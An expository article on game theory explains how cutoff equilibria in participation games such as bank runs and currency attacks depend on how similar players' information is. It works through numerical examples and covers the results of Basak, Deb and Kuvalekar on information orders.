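# Cutoff equilibria in participation games with common values, and how they change with information

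## The participation game and where a cutoff comes from

A participation game models a group whose members each choose whether to take part in something or stay out. Depositors choose whether to leave their money in a bank, speculators whether to sell a currency short, citizens whether to join a protest, and bidders whether to enter an auction. A participant's gain depends on how many others take part and on a fact that nobody observes directly, such as the health of the bank or the strength of the regime. Each player has only an imperfect private signal of that fact. Many of these games have an equilibrium in which each player takes part when her signal is at or above a fixed value, called the cutoff, and stays out when it is below.

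These are Bayesian games, or games with private information, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced in 1967 and 1968. Cutoffs became a subject of their own after Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme's 1993 work on global games, in which each player sees a slightly noisy signal of the true payoffs. Most research on global games is about when there is only one equilibrium. A separate line of research is about how the whole set of equilibria changes when signals become more accurate or more public, or when players come to see the same things.

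### The model

There are N players, and each chooses between participating and staying out. Write A for the number of other players who participate, and θ for the state, the unknown fact that affects everyone's payoff in the same way. The players share a prior belief about θ. Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar (2026), in *Similarity of Information in Games*, write the gain from participating, compared with staying out, as

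d(A,θ) = α(θ) + β(θ)h(A),

where h rises with A. The term α(θ) is the part of the gain that depends on the state alone. The factor β(θ) gives the direction and the strength of the effect that other participants have. If β is never negative, participation by others makes participating more attractive, and the players' choices are strategic complements. A depositor who is better off leaving her money in when others leave theirs is in this position. If β is negative the choices are strategic substitutes, as for a firm thinking of entering a market that has room for only a few; Basak and colleagues call these congestion games. β can also be positive in some states and negative in others, and then the game is neither.

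The information structure is the joint probability distribution of all N signals in each state. It determines each player's marginal distribution, which is the probability of each value of that player's signal in each state.

Values are common here because a single θ enters every player's payoff. In a private-values game, each player's gain depends on her own type, so d(A,θ) becomes d(A,s) for a player with signal s. For example, a firm has private values if it knows what a new technology is worth to itself and is uncertain only about how many other firms will adopt it. Another player's signal then matters to me only because it determines what she does, whereas with common values I would want to know it even if her action were fixed, because it is also informative about my own payoff.

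### One player

Where a cutoff comes from is easiest to see with nobody else in the game. Let there be two equally likely states, +1 and −1. Participating pays +1 in the good state and −1 in the bad one, and staying out pays nothing. The signal x is the state plus noise from a standard normal distribution. The ratio of the likelihood of x in the good state to its likelihood in the bad state is

e^(−(x−1)²/2) ÷ e^(−(x+1)²/2) = e^(2x),

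because (x+1)² − (x−1)² = 4x. The prior odds are even, so e^(2x) is also the posterior odds, and the posterior probability of the good state is

p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2x)).

The expected gain from participating is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the good state given the signal x. The gain is positive when x is above 0 and negative when x is below 0, so the cutoff is 0. The probability of the good state is 0.73 at a signal of 0.5 and 0.88 at a signal of 1. This rule is the best available, but in the bad state noise still lifts the signal above 0 about 16% of the time, and the player participates by mistake.

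The cutoff is 0 only because the stakes are symmetric. Suppose a mistake in the bad state causes a loss of L instead of 1, and let the noise have standard deviation σ. The likelihood ratio is then e^(2x/σ²), and the player participates when it is at least L, or x ≥ (σ²/2) ln L. With L = 3, the cutoff is 0.55 for σ = 1 and 0.14 for σ = ½, so better information makes the player bolder. If L were below 1, the cutoff would be negative, and better information would make her more careful. If L = 1, precision does not affect the cutoff.

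The best rule is a cutoff here because e^(2x) rises with x. A signal has the monotone likelihood ratio property if, for any two states, the ratio of its likelihood in the higher state to its likelihood in the lower one rises with the signal. Normal noise has this property, but Cauchy noise, which is also bell-shaped with far heavier tails, does not. In the same two-state problem, the Cauchy likelihood ratio is (1 + (x+1)²)/(1 + (x−1)²), which rises to about 5.8 near x = 1.4 and then falls back towards 1. A player facing L = 3 would participate for signals between 0.59 and 3.41 and stay out above that, because a very high signal, such as 10, is almost certainly the result of extreme noise and is nearly as likely in one state as in the other.

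### Several players and two constraints

A strategy gives an action for every signal the player might receive. A set of strategies is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if each player, whatever her signal, does as well as she can in expectation given that signal and given the strategies of the others. Suppose all the others use the cutoff k. A player with signal s then has an expected gain from participating of

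D(s,k) = Σ μ(θ|s) ( α(θ) + β(θ) E(h(A) | s,θ) ),

where the sum runs over the states and μ(θ|s) is her posterior belief. If h(A) is simply A, the last expectation is N − 1 times the probability that any one other player has a signal at or above k. For k to be an equilibrium cutoff, two constraints have to hold:

- Participation: D(s,k) ≥ 0 for every signal s at or above k.
- Non-participation: D(s,k) ≤ 0 for every signal s below k.

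The usual shortcut is to look for the signal at which a player is indifferent, by solving D(k,k) = 0. When signals are continuous and D has no jumps, any cutoff inside the range of signals must solve this equation. But a solution need not be an equilibrium. Take two players in the two-state normal model, with signals that are independent once the state is given, and let

d(A,θ) = θ + b(A − ½).

The other player's participation adds b/2 to the gain and her absence subtracts b/2. If she uses the cutoff 0, she participates with probability 0.841 in the good state and 0.159 in the bad one, and a little algebra gives

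D(x,0) = (1 + 0.341b)(2p(x) − 1).

At x = 0 this is zero for every value of b, so the indifference condition always holds. Now set b = −4, a case of heavy congestion. The first bracket becomes −0.37, and the signs are the wrong way round: a player with a good signal loses by participating and a player with a bad signal gains. A good signal is good news about the state, but it is also news that the other player probably has a good signal and will be in the way, and at b = −4 the crowding outweighs the good news. No other value of k solves D(k,k) = 0, nor is it an equilibrium for both always to participate or for neither ever to do so. The game has no symmetric cutoff equilibrium. (It does have a lopsided one, in which one player always participates and the other never does.)

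When signals take only a few values, there may be no signal at which a player is exactly indifferent, so only the two constraints characterize the cutoff. Basak and colleagues use finite signals throughout and allow for cases where no cutoff equilibrium exists.

### When the best reply to a cutoff is a cutoff

At b = −4, the best reply to a cutoff strategy was not a cutoff strategy. Single crossing rules this out. It requires that, as the signal rises, the expected gain from participating change sign at most once, and only from negative to positive. *Single Crossing Properties and the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games* (Athey 2001) makes this a condition on the game as a whole by requiring a player's expected payoff to satisfy single crossing whenever all her opponents use strategies in which higher signals lead to higher actions.

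The existence of a cutoff equilibrium then follows from a fixed-point argument. A strategy that never falls as the signal rises is a step function, so the signals at which it jumps describe it completely. With two actions there is one jump, so each player's strategy is a single number. Single crossing guarantees that the set of optimal jump points has no gaps, and Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then gives a cutoff for each player that is a best reply to the others' cutoffs. The argument needs signals that have a density, so that no single value has positive probability. Otherwise, what an opponent does exactly at the opponent's own cutoff might matter to a player. Reny's *On the Existence of Monotone Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games* later extended the result to much more general actions and signals.

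Single crossing is a property of expected payoffs, after averaging over what the others do, so it depends on both the payoffs and the signals. Athey shows that it is enough for the gain from a higher action to rise with the other players' actions and with all the types, and for the types to be affiliated. Affiliation is a strong form of positive dependence in which high values of one type make high values of the others more likely. Signals that satisfy the monotone likelihood ratio property and are independent given the state are affiliated. Positive dependence helps when the choices are complements, because a high signal suggests both that the state is good and that others are more likely to participate. With substitutes, the same dependence works against single crossing, as it did at b = −4. Complementarity isn't necessary, however. At b = −1 the factor 1 + 0.341b is still positive, and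 0 is an equilibrium cutoff. In this example, 0 stops being an equilibrium cutoff only when congestion is stronger than b = −2.93.

Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, study how far complementarity can be weakened with a large population of players. If, at the candidate cutoff, the gain from participating falls over some range as participation rises, there is always a noise distribution under which that cutoff is not an equilibrium. If the noise has the monotone likelihood ratio property, however, it is enough to assume that the gain changes sign at most once, from negative to positive, as participation rises. Some models of bank runs satisfy only this weaker assumption. The result is also weaker, because there is exactly one symmetric cutoff equilibrium, at least with a uniform prior, but the argument does not exclude equilibria of other forms.

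### What strategic complements add

With complements, a player's best cutoff moves in the same direction as the other players' cutoffs. If the others become more cautious, participating is worth less to her, so she becomes more cautious too. This makes it possible to find equilibria by iterating best responses from the lowest and highest cutoffs.

In the two-player example with b = 1, if the other player always participates, the gain from participating is 2p(x) − 1 + ½, and the best reply is a cutoff of −0.55. The best reply to −0.55 is −0.10, the best reply to that is −0.02, and the sequence converges to 0. If we start instead with a player who never participates, the cutoffs are 0.55, 0.10, 0.02 and so on, falling to 0. Both sequences converge to the same cutoff, so 0 is the only equilibrium. With b = 3, the best reply to a player who always participates is to participate at every signal,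 and the best reply to one who never participates is to stay out at every signal. Both sequences therefore stay where they start, and both extremes are equilibria. There are three more equilibria between them, with cutoffs at about −1.89, 0 and 1.89.

The general result is due to Timothy Van Zandt and Xavier Vives, whose article appeared in 2007 after a working paper, Vives and Van Zandt (2003), *Monotone Equilibria in Bayesian Games of Strategic Complementarities*. For a participation game their assumptions come down to three:

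- The gain from participating rises with the number of others who participate.
- The gain rises with the state.
- A player with a higher signal has higher beliefs about the state and about the other players' signals, in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance: she gives at least as much probability to their being above any given level.

There is then an equilibrium with the most participation and another with the least, and both are in cutoff strategies. Vives (2007) explains in *Games of Strategic Complementarities* that there may be other equilibria in which participation does not rise steadily with the signal, but they all lie between those two. So it is usually safe to study only cutoffs in a coordination game when the concern is the largest or smallest possible turnout. The result covers both discrete and continuous signals and doesn't need a common prior, as Vives and Vravosinos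 (2024) point out in their survey, *Strategic complementarity in games*.

A known trick for carrying such results over to two-player games of substitutes is to reverse the order of one player's actions, which turns the game into one of complements. This restores the existence of equilibrium but not the cutoff form, because the player whose actions were reversed now has reason to choose a lower (relabelled) action when the state is better. The trick does not help with three or more players.

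When participation decisions are complements, an upward shift in every player's beliefs at every signal lowers the cutoffs in both the largest and the smallest equilibrium, or leaves them unchanged. Participation in these equilibria therefore rises or stays the same. Many changes in information do not shift all beliefs upwards, and their effects have to be worked out from the constraints.

### How information gets into the constraints

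The expected gain at a given signal s splits into parts:

D(s,k) = E(α(θ)|s) + E(β(θ)|s) · E(h(A)|s) + Cov(β(θ), h(A) | s).

The expectations of α and β depend only on what the player believes about the state, so they reflect only fundamental uncertainty. In the one-player problem, σ moved the cutoff through these expectations.

The expectation of h(A) is a matter of strategic uncertainty: how many others have signals on the participating side of the cutoff? It can change while beliefs about payoffs stay put, and a private-values example from Vives shows this cleanly. A large population decides whether to adopt a technology. Adoption is worth the fraction of the population that adopts, minus the player's own cost. Costs are normal with mean m and standard deviation σ, and any two players' costs have correlation ρ. Players adopt when their cost is below a cutoff c (the signal here is minus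 the cost), and the cutoff solves

c = Φ( √((1−ρ)/(1+ρ)) · (c − m)/σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Set m = 0 and σ = 1. With independent costs c is 0.78, and 78% of the population adopts. With a correlation of 0.8 the cutoff falls to 0.58, and on average 72% adopt. No one's own cost has changed, and neither has the distribution of costs. But a player at the margin has a cost above the average, and when costs are correlated she infers that other people's costs are high as well and expects fewer of them to adopt. Morris, Shin and Yildiz, in *Common belief foundations of global games*, trace the uniqueness results of the global-games literature to beliefs of just this sort, the probability a player gives to her own payoff parameter being higher than her opponent's.

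The covariance is there because other people's participation can carry news about the state. If β is the same in every state the covariance is zero, and only the expected turnout matters. It matters a great deal when a player's choice makes a difference only in certain events. Suppose one participant is enough to bring about an outcome worth θ to everyone, and further participants add nothing. The gain from participating is θ if A = 0 and zero otherwise, so that

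D(s,k) = Σ μ(θ|s) · P(A = 0 | s,θ) · θ.

Each state's weight is the posterior probability of that state multiplied by the probability that nobody else acts in it. Up to a constant, these weights are the beliefs the player would hold if she learned that she was pivotal, meaning that her choice decides the outcome. When the others use a cutoff, their staying out is bad news, so she should require a higher signal than she would if she were alone. The same reasoning applies to voters and bidders. It doesn't apply under private values, where the others' signals contain no information about a player's own payoff.

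### Marginal and joint distributions

By Bayes' rule, the posterior belief μ(θ|s) depends only on the prior and the marginal distributions of the signals. Two information structures with the same marginals therefore give every player the same belief about the state at every signal, even if their joint distributions differ. Basak and colleagues use this to isolate what they call similarity of information, by changing the joint distribution while holding the marginals fixed. Fundamental uncertainty does not change, so any change in the equilibria must come from beliefs about the other players.

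Making the signals more precise changes their marginals. If the noise terms are independent, it also brings the signals closer together, so players learn more about both the state and one another. Players also learn more about both from a new public announcement.

In the two-player example, changing only the joint distribution of the signals changes the equilibrium constraints. If each player's signal is still the state plus standard normal noise, but both players receive the same draw of the noise, their signals are identical. The participation constraint then becomes 2p(x) − 1 + b/2 ≥ 0 at every x above the cutoff, and the non-participation constraint becomes 2p(x) − 1 − b/2 ≤ 0 at every x below it.

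| Effect of the other player (b) | Symmetric equilibrium cutoffs, independent noise | Symmetric equilibrium cutoffs, identical signals |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (strong complements) | −1.89, 0, 1.89, and always or never participating | every cutoff, and always or never participating |
| 1 (mild complements) | 0 | every cutoff from −0.55 to 0.55 |
| −1 (mild substitutes) | 0 | none |
| −4 (strong substitutes) | none | none |

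With complements, identical signals turn a single cutoff equilibrium into an interval of them. At most of these cutoffs no player is indifferent, because a player whose signal is just above the cutoff knows that the other will participate, a player whose signal is just below knows that the other will not, and each strictly prefers to do the same as the other. With mild substitutes, identical signals instead eliminate the only symmetric cutoff equilibrium.

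The prediction about good news does not apply to this comparison, because a player with a high signal has become more confident that the other will participate, while a player with a low signal has become less confident. Correlation does not reliably predict the outcome either. In the adoption game, the cutoff is unique for any correlation below 1 (given m = 0 and σ = 1), and it approaches ½ as the correlation approaches 1. But at a correlation of exactly 1, every cutoff between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium.

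## A bank run: why more correlated signals can destroy an equilibrium

In a game with two depositors, more highly correlated signals can eliminate the equilibrium with the larger run, even though one might expect people who read the same news to panic together more easily. This result bears on the run on Silicon Valley Bank, which Basak and colleagues take as their motivating case. They suggest that greater uniformity in people's information, produced by algorithms that target content, was arguably responsible for the run. Whether theory supports this suggestion depends on what "more uniform" means, and the two-depositor result applies if it means more highly correlated signals.

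### Two depositors

Each of two depositors either stays or runs. Running pays 0. Staying pays θ if the other depositor stays and θ − 1 if the other runs, where θ is the health of the bank and equals −½, ½ or 3/2. Staying is best at θ = 3/2 and running is best at θ = −½, whatever the other does. At θ = ½ each depositor wants to do what the other does. Participating here means staying, so α(θ) = θ − 1, β = 1 and h(A) = A. If the other stays with probability q, staying pays θ − 1 + q on average.

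Let the prior probabilities of the three states, from worst to best, be 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Each depositor receives a low, middle or high signal. When θ is −½, both receive the low signal, and when θ is 3/2, both receive the high one. When θ is ½, any pair of signals can occur. The table shows the probability of each pair in that state, and the arrows show a change in these probabilities, discussed below.

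| | Other's signal low | Other's signal middle | Other's signal high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Own signal low** | 0.10 → 0.14 | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.30 |
| **Own signal middle** | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.14 → 0.16 | 0.30 |
| **Own signal high** | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.14 → 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

A depositor who receives a high or low signal has the same best choice whatever the other depositor does. After a high signal, the probability that θ is 3/2 is 0.40/0.48, or 0.83, and staying pays 0.33 on average even if the other is certain to run. After a low signal, the probability that θ is −½ is 0.40/0.46, or 0.87, and staying loses 0.37 on average even if the other is certain to stay. Her best choice depends on the other depositor only after the middle signal. That signal occurs only when θ is ½, so she knows the state and is uncertain only about whether the other will stay. Staying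 then pays her q − ½.

That leaves two candidates for a symmetric equilibrium in pure strategies. In the large-run equilibrium each depositor stays only after a high signal, and in the small-run equilibrium each runs only after a low one.

Before the change, if the other depositor stays only on a high signal, a depositor with a middle signal expects the other to stay with probability 0.14/0.30 = 0.467. Staying pays her −0.033, so she runs, and the large-run equilibrium holds. If the other depositor stays on a middle or a high signal, this probability is 0.20/0.30 = 0.667. Staying then pays her 0.167, so she stays, and the small-run equilibrium holds too.

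The change leaves every row and column total the same, so each depositor's signal is as informative about the bank as before. If we score the signals −1, 0 and 1, their correlation in the middle state rises from 0.07 to 0.19. But a depositor with a middle signal now believes the other has a high signal with probability 0.16/0.30 = 0.533. If the other stays only on a high signal, her expected payoff from staying is +0.033, so she no longer wants to run and the large-run equilibrium disappears. The small-run equilibrium survives because, when the other stays on a middle or a high signal, her expected payoff from staying is now 0.233, well above zero.

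The expected number of depositors who run is 1.04 in the large-run equilibrium and 0.92 in the small-run equilibrium. The worst equilibrium outcome has therefore improved, although the signals are more correlated and no depositor knows more about the bank than before.

In Basak and colleagues' version, signals are noisy in the extreme states too. Each signal matches the state with probability p, which is high enough for the extreme signals still to be decisive. When θ is ½, a parameter raises the chance that both signals are high or both are low. The large-run equilibrium exists only while that parameter is below a threshold, and just above the threshold only the small-run equilibrium remains. This result requires some asymmetry, which they put in the prior by making the best state twice as likely as the worst. In the table above, the asymmetry is in the signals, since a high signal is more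 likely than a low one in the middle state. If we swap high and low in the table, higher correlation eliminates the small run instead, so correlation doesn't consistently favour one equilibrium over the other.

### Averages and incentives

The large-run equilibrium has its cutoff between the middle and the high signal. In the middle state, the probability that both depositors are below this cutoff stays at 0.36 when signals become more correlated, but that figure is an average over two kinds of depositor. A depositor with a low signal becomes more confident that the other is also below the cutoff (from 0.667 to 0.733), which changes nothing because that depositor was going to run anyway. A depositor with a middle signal becomes less confident (from 0.533 to 0.467). The non-participation constraint has to hold at every signal below the cutoff, and it was already close to failing at the middle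 signal, so the loss of confidence there destroys the equilibrium.

A more basic defect of correlation is that it also depends on the numbers assigned to the signal values. *Increasing Interdependence of Multivariate Distributions* (Meyer and Strulovici, 2011) shows this with another example, which has three signal values. In one distribution, the pairs (low, middle), (middle, low), (middle, middle) and (high, high) each have probability ¼. In the other, the pairs (low, low), (middle, middle), (middle, high) and (high, middle) do. The marginals are the same, and the first distribution has the higher correlation only if the number assigned to "middle" is below the midpoint of the other two. If we merge low and middle, the correlation is 1 in the first distribution and −⅓ in the second. If we merge middle and high instead, the two correlations are swapped.

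A cutoff strategy merges signals in this way, since the other player cares only about which side of the cutoff a signal is on. With a cutoff between middle and high, players always take the same action under the first distribution but not the second. With a cutoff between low and middle, the reverse is true. Neither distribution makes coordination easier at every cutoff, so we cannot summarize how they compare with a single number.

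The supermodular order avoids this dependence on scale. A function of several variables is supermodular if raising two of them together adds at least as much as the two separate increases would. One distribution is above another in the supermodular order if every supermodular function has at least as high an expectation under the first. In *Beyond Correlation* (2013), Meyer and Strulovici prove that this ranking still holds after any merging of neighbouring categories. They also show that one distribution ranks above another exactly when a sequence of small moves, called marginal-preserving alignments, turns the lower one into the higher one. Each move takes two neighbouring values of one variable and two of another, makes the pairs "both higher" and "both lower" more likely, and makes the two mixed pairs less likely by the same amount.

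The change in the bank example is a supermodular increase. It consists of three such moves:

- The pairs (low, low) and (middle, middle) gain 0.04 each, and (low, middle) and (middle, low) lose 0.04 each.
- The pairs (low, middle) and (middle, high) gain 0.02 each, and (low, high) and (middle, middle) lose 0.02 each.
- The same move as the last, with the two depositors' places exchanged.

The last two moves destroy the large-run equilibrium. They bring very different signals closer together, partly by taking probability from the event that both depositors have the middle signal. Using another standard order of interdependence would not change this result. Meyer and Strulovici compare five such orders and prove that all five coincide when there are only two variables, so all five would rank the changed signals as more interdependent.

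### Two orders built on each player's beliefs

Basak and colleagues therefore define similarity by what a player believes about another player's signal once she has seen her own. Take two joint distributions, F and G, with the same marginals, and assume that both are exchangeable, which means that swapping the players' names changes no probability. Write F(s′|s) for the probability under F that another given player has signal s′ when one's own signal is s. Then F is above G in the order of concentration along the diagonal, or CAD, if for every signal s

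- F(s|s) ≥ G(s|s), and
- F(s′|s) ≤ G(s′|s) for every other signal s′.

When signals become more correlated, each player thinks any other player is at least as likely as before to have the same signal as her, and no more likely to have any particular different signal. Suppose a set K contains her own signal. Each signal outside K is then no more likely than before, so the other player's signal is at least as likely as before to be in K. Summing over the other players, the expected number with signals in K also rises or stays the same.

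The order is equivalent to an older one in Meyer's *Interdependence in Multivariate Distributions* (1990), which is about how unequal people's rewards turn out to be when the rewards are uncertain. If two people's rewards tend to be high together and low together, there will be little inequality afterwards, whatever each person's own prospects were. With two players, a CAD increase is always a finite sequence of swaps. Each swap takes any two signals, makes it more likely that both players have the first and that both have the second, and makes the two mixed pairs less likely by the same amount. These swaps resemble the marginal-preserving alignments, but they only add probability to the diagonal of the table.

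CAD says nothing about near misses. If two signals that used to be far apart are now close together but still not equal, CAD does not count this as greater similarity. Contour-set CAD, or cCAD, does, provided that the signals have an order. It requires that, for every signal s and every cutoff k,

- if s is at or above k, the probability that another player is also at or above k is no lower under F than under G, and
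- if s is below k, the probability that another player is also below k is no lower under F than under G.

cCAD is equivalent to requiring that every interval containing a player's own signal becomes at least as likely to contain another player's. Under cCAD, the other's signal becomes no more likely to fall below the interval or above it, so it must be at least as likely to fall inside. Basak and colleagues give an example with signals 1 to 4 in which a small probability moves from the pairs (1,3), (2,4), (3,1) and (4,2) to (1,1), (2,3), (3,2) and (4,4). A player with signal 2 now thinks it more likely that the other has a 3, which violates CAD. But the extra probability came from 4, which is further from 2, and the example satisfies cCAD.

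The more correlated signals in the bank example satisfy neither order. If we instead apply one of Meyer's swaps to the original signals, we add 0.04 to each of (middle, middle) and (high, high) and subtract 0.04 from each of (middle, high) and (high, middle). The rows of the table become (0.10, 0.10, 0.10), (0.10, 0.10, 0.10) and (0.10, 0.10, 0.20), and both equilibria survive.

| Signals when θ = ½ | Correlation | Gain from staying on a middle signal, if the other stays only on high | Gain from staying on a middle signal, if the other stays on middle or high | Equilibria |
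|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.07 | −0.033 | 0.167 | large run and small run |
| After the CAD increase | 0.13 | −0.167 | 0.167 | large run and small run |
| More correlated | 0.19 | 0.033 | 0.233 | small run only |

With two players, any cCAD increase is also a supermodular increase, so the belief-based orders are stricter. With three or more players, neither kind of order implies the other.

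### Why every cutoff equilibrium survives

The main result for common values, Theorem 2 of *Similarity of Information in Games*, applies to coordination games in which β is never negative and h is affine, so each additional participant adds the same amount to h. Suppose that F and G have the same marginals in every state, and that F is above G in the cCAD order in every state where they differ. Then every cutoff equilibrium under G is also a cutoff equilibrium under F.

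The proof is short. Write h(A) = cA + e, with c at least zero, and take any cutoff k that is an equilibrium under G. Let q(s,θ) be the probability under G that another given player has a signal at or above k, when one's own signal is s and the state is θ. Let q′(s,θ) be the same probability under F. If all the others use the cutoff k, a player with signal s expects (N − 1)q(s,θ) of them to participate in state θ, so her expected gain from participating under G is

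D(s,k) = Σ μ(θ|s) ( α(θ) + β(θ)(c(N − 1)q(s,θ) + e) ).

Under F, the posterior μ(θ|s) is the same, because the marginals are. The terms in α and e are therefore the same too, and they cancel when we subtract. If D′ is the gain under F,

D′(s,k) − D(s,k) = c(N − 1) Σ μ(θ|s) β(θ) ( q′(s,θ) − q(s,θ) ).

For any signal at or above k, cCAD implies that q′ is at least as large as q in every state. No other factor is negative, so D′ is at least D. Because k was an equilibrium under G, D was at least zero, so D′ is too, and the participation constraint still holds.

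If a player's signal is below k, cCAD implies that the other player's signal is at least as likely as before to be below k too, so q′ is at most q in every state. D′ is then at most D, which was at most zero, so the non-participation constraint still holds. Both constraints hold at every signal, so k is an equilibrium under F. The same argument applies to any equilibrium cutoff, so none is lost.

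This argument uses neither single crossing nor the monotone likelihood ratio property, which help to establish that a cutoff equilibrium exists. Here the equilibrium already exists, and greater similarity can only reinforce what each player was doing. The argument does depend on the sign of β. In congestion games the inequalities reverse, and more similar information removes equilibria instead of adding them. *Similarity of Information and Collective Action* (Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar, 2026) finds that more similar information may either help or hinder participants who are also tempted to free-ride.

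In the bank example, q rose from 0.467 to 0.533 at the middle signal and the cutoff of the large-run equilibrium, even though that equilibrium has the depositor run at that signal. An increase of this kind at one signal is enough to destroy an equilibrium.

### Is cCAD also necessary?

After a cCAD increase, every cutoff equilibrium survives in every game of this class. The converse would be that if F is not above G in the cCAD order, some game in the class loses an equilibrium when the information changes from G to F.

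The idea is easiest to see with private values, where Theorem 1 shows that CAD is equivalent to a larger set of symmetric pure-strategy equilibria. If CAD fails, there is a signal s* and a set K containing it such that a player with s* finds it less likely under F than under G that another player's signal is in K. With private values, α depends on a player's own signal, so we can choose it signal by signal. We make participation unattractive enough outside K that nobody there ever participates, make it attractive at every signal in K other than s*, and set α(s*) so that a player with s* is exactly indifferent under G when everyone in K participates. Participation by exactly the signals in K is then an equilibrium under G. It is not an equilibrium under F, because a player with s* expects fewer others to join her and strictly prefers to stay out. No equilibrium with as much participation can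 replace it, since players with signals outside K never participate.

K can be any set here, not just an interval, which is why private values require CAD. In the common-value theorem, only cutoff equilibria have to survive, so the weaker order is enough.

With common values, this construction can fail. α now depends on the state, and a player with signal s cares about its average under her posterior belief, so changing α in one state changes the incentives at every signal that leaves that state possible. Suppose there are two states and three signals, which give the good state probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The average of α is then linear in this probability. If cCAD fails at the highest signal for a cutoff at the middle one, the construction requires a player with the highest signal to be indifferent, one with the middle signal to gain strictly and one with the lowest to lose strictly.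 The average of α would have to be highest at the middle signal, which is impossible for a linear function.

Basak and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the posteriors are affinely independent, meaning that no posterior is a weighted combination of the others with weights that sum to one and may be negative. They can then choose α so that its average at s* is higher than at every signal below the cutoff and lower than at every other signal above the cutoff. They set β to zero in every state except the one where cCAD fails, and keep it small enough there to preserve the strict inequalities. Adding a constant to α makes a player with s* exactly indifferent under G, and the argument finishes as before. A similar construction works if the failure is at a signal below the cutoff.

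Under this condition, three statements are equivalent. First, F is above G in the cCAD order in every state where they differ. Second, every game in the class keeps all its cutoff equilibria when F replaces G. Third, in every such game, the highest equilibrium participation is at least as high under F as under G, and the lowest is at least as low.

The condition is demanding, because there can be at most as many affinely independent posteriors as there are states. It always fails in a model with two states and more than two informative signals, but it holds in the bank example, which has three states and three signals. The forward half of the theorem does not need the condition, and Basak and colleagues note that the converse may hold under a weaker one.

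### When β is the same in every state

The theorem requires greater similarity in each state because others' participation may matter more in some states than in others. Suppose that a player with a certain signal thinks two states equally likely, and that others with signals on her side of the cutoff participate. The chance that another player is on her side rises from 0.5 to 0.7 in the first state and falls from 0.5 to 0.4 in the second, so on average it rises by 0.05. If there is one other player and β is 1 in both states, her gain from participating also rises by 0.05. But if β is 0 in the first state and 2 in the second, her gain falls by 0.1, because similarity has fallen in the only state where the other player's participation affects her gain.

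If β is the same in every state, it factors out of the sum in the proof, leaving the average of q′ − q over the states. It is then enough for F to be above G in the cCAD order after averaging over the states, with the marginals still fixed in each state. This is Theorem 4, which again has a converse for affinely independent posteriors. β is constant in the bank game because the other depositor's decision to stay is worth 1 in every state.

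In a currency attack, the effect of one more participant can vary with the state. Let participating mean not selling the currency short. A speculator who sells short gains b(θ) if the government devalues and loses c otherwise. If p is the probability that the currency holds, the gain from not selling is (b(θ) + c)p − b(θ). Suppose that p rises linearly with the number of speculators who hold back. Each of them then raises the gain from not selling by an amount proportional to b(θ) + c, which is larger in states where a devaluation would be more profitable. More similar signals matter more in those states, so an improvement on average may not be enough.

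### Payoffs with a threshold

In the proof, cCAD determines how many others a player expects to participate, and with affine payoffs that is all she needs to know. Assuming affine payoffs is restrictive only with more than two players, because with two players h takes only two values and so is always affine. Payoffs in a bank run may not be affine, because the bank may survive if enough depositors stay and fail otherwise, so that one more depositor makes no difference until the number approaches a threshold.

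A three-player example, which Basak and colleagues credit to Meyer and Strulovici, shows the problem. Each player's signal is high or low with equal probability. Under G, either exactly one player has a high signal (probability ¼ for each of the three) or all three do (probability ¼). Under F, all three signals are low with probability ⅓, exactly two are high with probability ½ in total, and all three are high with probability ⅙. Whichever signal a player has, the probability that another given player has the same one is ½ under G and ⅔ under F, so F is above G in the CAD order. But the probability that all three signals are high is lower under F, so F is not above G in the supermodular order.

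Suppose that only players with high signals would ever join a project, and that joining costs 0.4. If each other participant is worth ½, a player with a high signal expects one other participant under G and 4/3 under F, so her gain from joining is 0.1 under G and 0.27 under F. Suppose instead that the project is worth 1 if both of the others join and nothing otherwise. A player with a high signal then expects both to join with probability ½ under G and ⅓ under F, so her gain falls from 0.1 to −0.07. Signals are more similar under F than under G by the CAD measure, but an equilibrium in which players with high signals participate exists under G and not under F.

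Strong CAD, or sCAD, handles such cases by comparing the whole distribution of the number of other players with signals in K, for any set K that contains a player's own signal. For every m, the probability that at least m others have signals in K must be at least as high under F as under G. The three-player example fails this test at m = 2. In Theorem 3, Basak and colleagues prove that F is above G in the sCAD order if and only if no private-value coordination game loses an equilibrium, for any increasing h. The proof that sCAD preserves equilibria carries over to common values if the sCAD comparison holds in every state, because the expectation of any increasing h then moves in the right direction at each signal. They do not show that sCAD is necessary with common values.

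### Beliefs about beliefs

Greater similarity also makes it easier for players to hold beliefs in common. An event is common p-belief if everyone assigns it probability at least p, everyone assigns probability at least p to everyone doing so, and so on indefinitely. When p = 1, this is essentially common knowledge.

In the bank game the relevant belief level is ½, because a depositor with a middle signal runs if she thinks the other is at least as likely to run as to stay. The bank is not strong when θ is at most ½. Depositors with low or middle signals assign this event a probability of 1, and those with high signals assign it only 0.17. Under the original signals, a depositor with a middle signal assigns a probability of 0.533 to the other having a low or middle signal, and one with a low signal assigns it 0.96. Both probabilities exceed ½, so the same reasoning applies at every higher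 order of belief, and at low and middle signals it is common ½-belief that the bank is not strong.

Under the more correlated signals, the probability falls from 0.533 to 0.467. A depositor with a middle signal still knows that the bank is not strong, but no longer thinks it likely enough that the other depositor believes this too. She drops out at the second level, leaving only depositors with low signals. The large-run equilibrium disappears at the same point and for the same reason.

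A CAD increase never has this effect. It doesn't change each player's own belief about the state, so the set of signals at which players give an event a probability of at least p stays the same. A player whose signal is in that set becomes more confident that the others' signals are in it too, so the set that survives the second level can only grow, and so can the set at every later level. Public signals also create common beliefs, but they change players' beliefs about the state.

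The same reasoning extends beyond equilibrium. An action is rationalizable for a player if it survives the repeated deletion of actions that are never best, given what the others might still do. Basak and colleagues study a private-value version of the two-player game, in which each player knows her own value of investing and loses 1 if she invests and the other does not. They prove that any action that is rationalizable at some signal remains so after a CAD increase. More similar information therefore widens the range of behaviour consistent with rationality, even when players have no particular equilibrium in mind.

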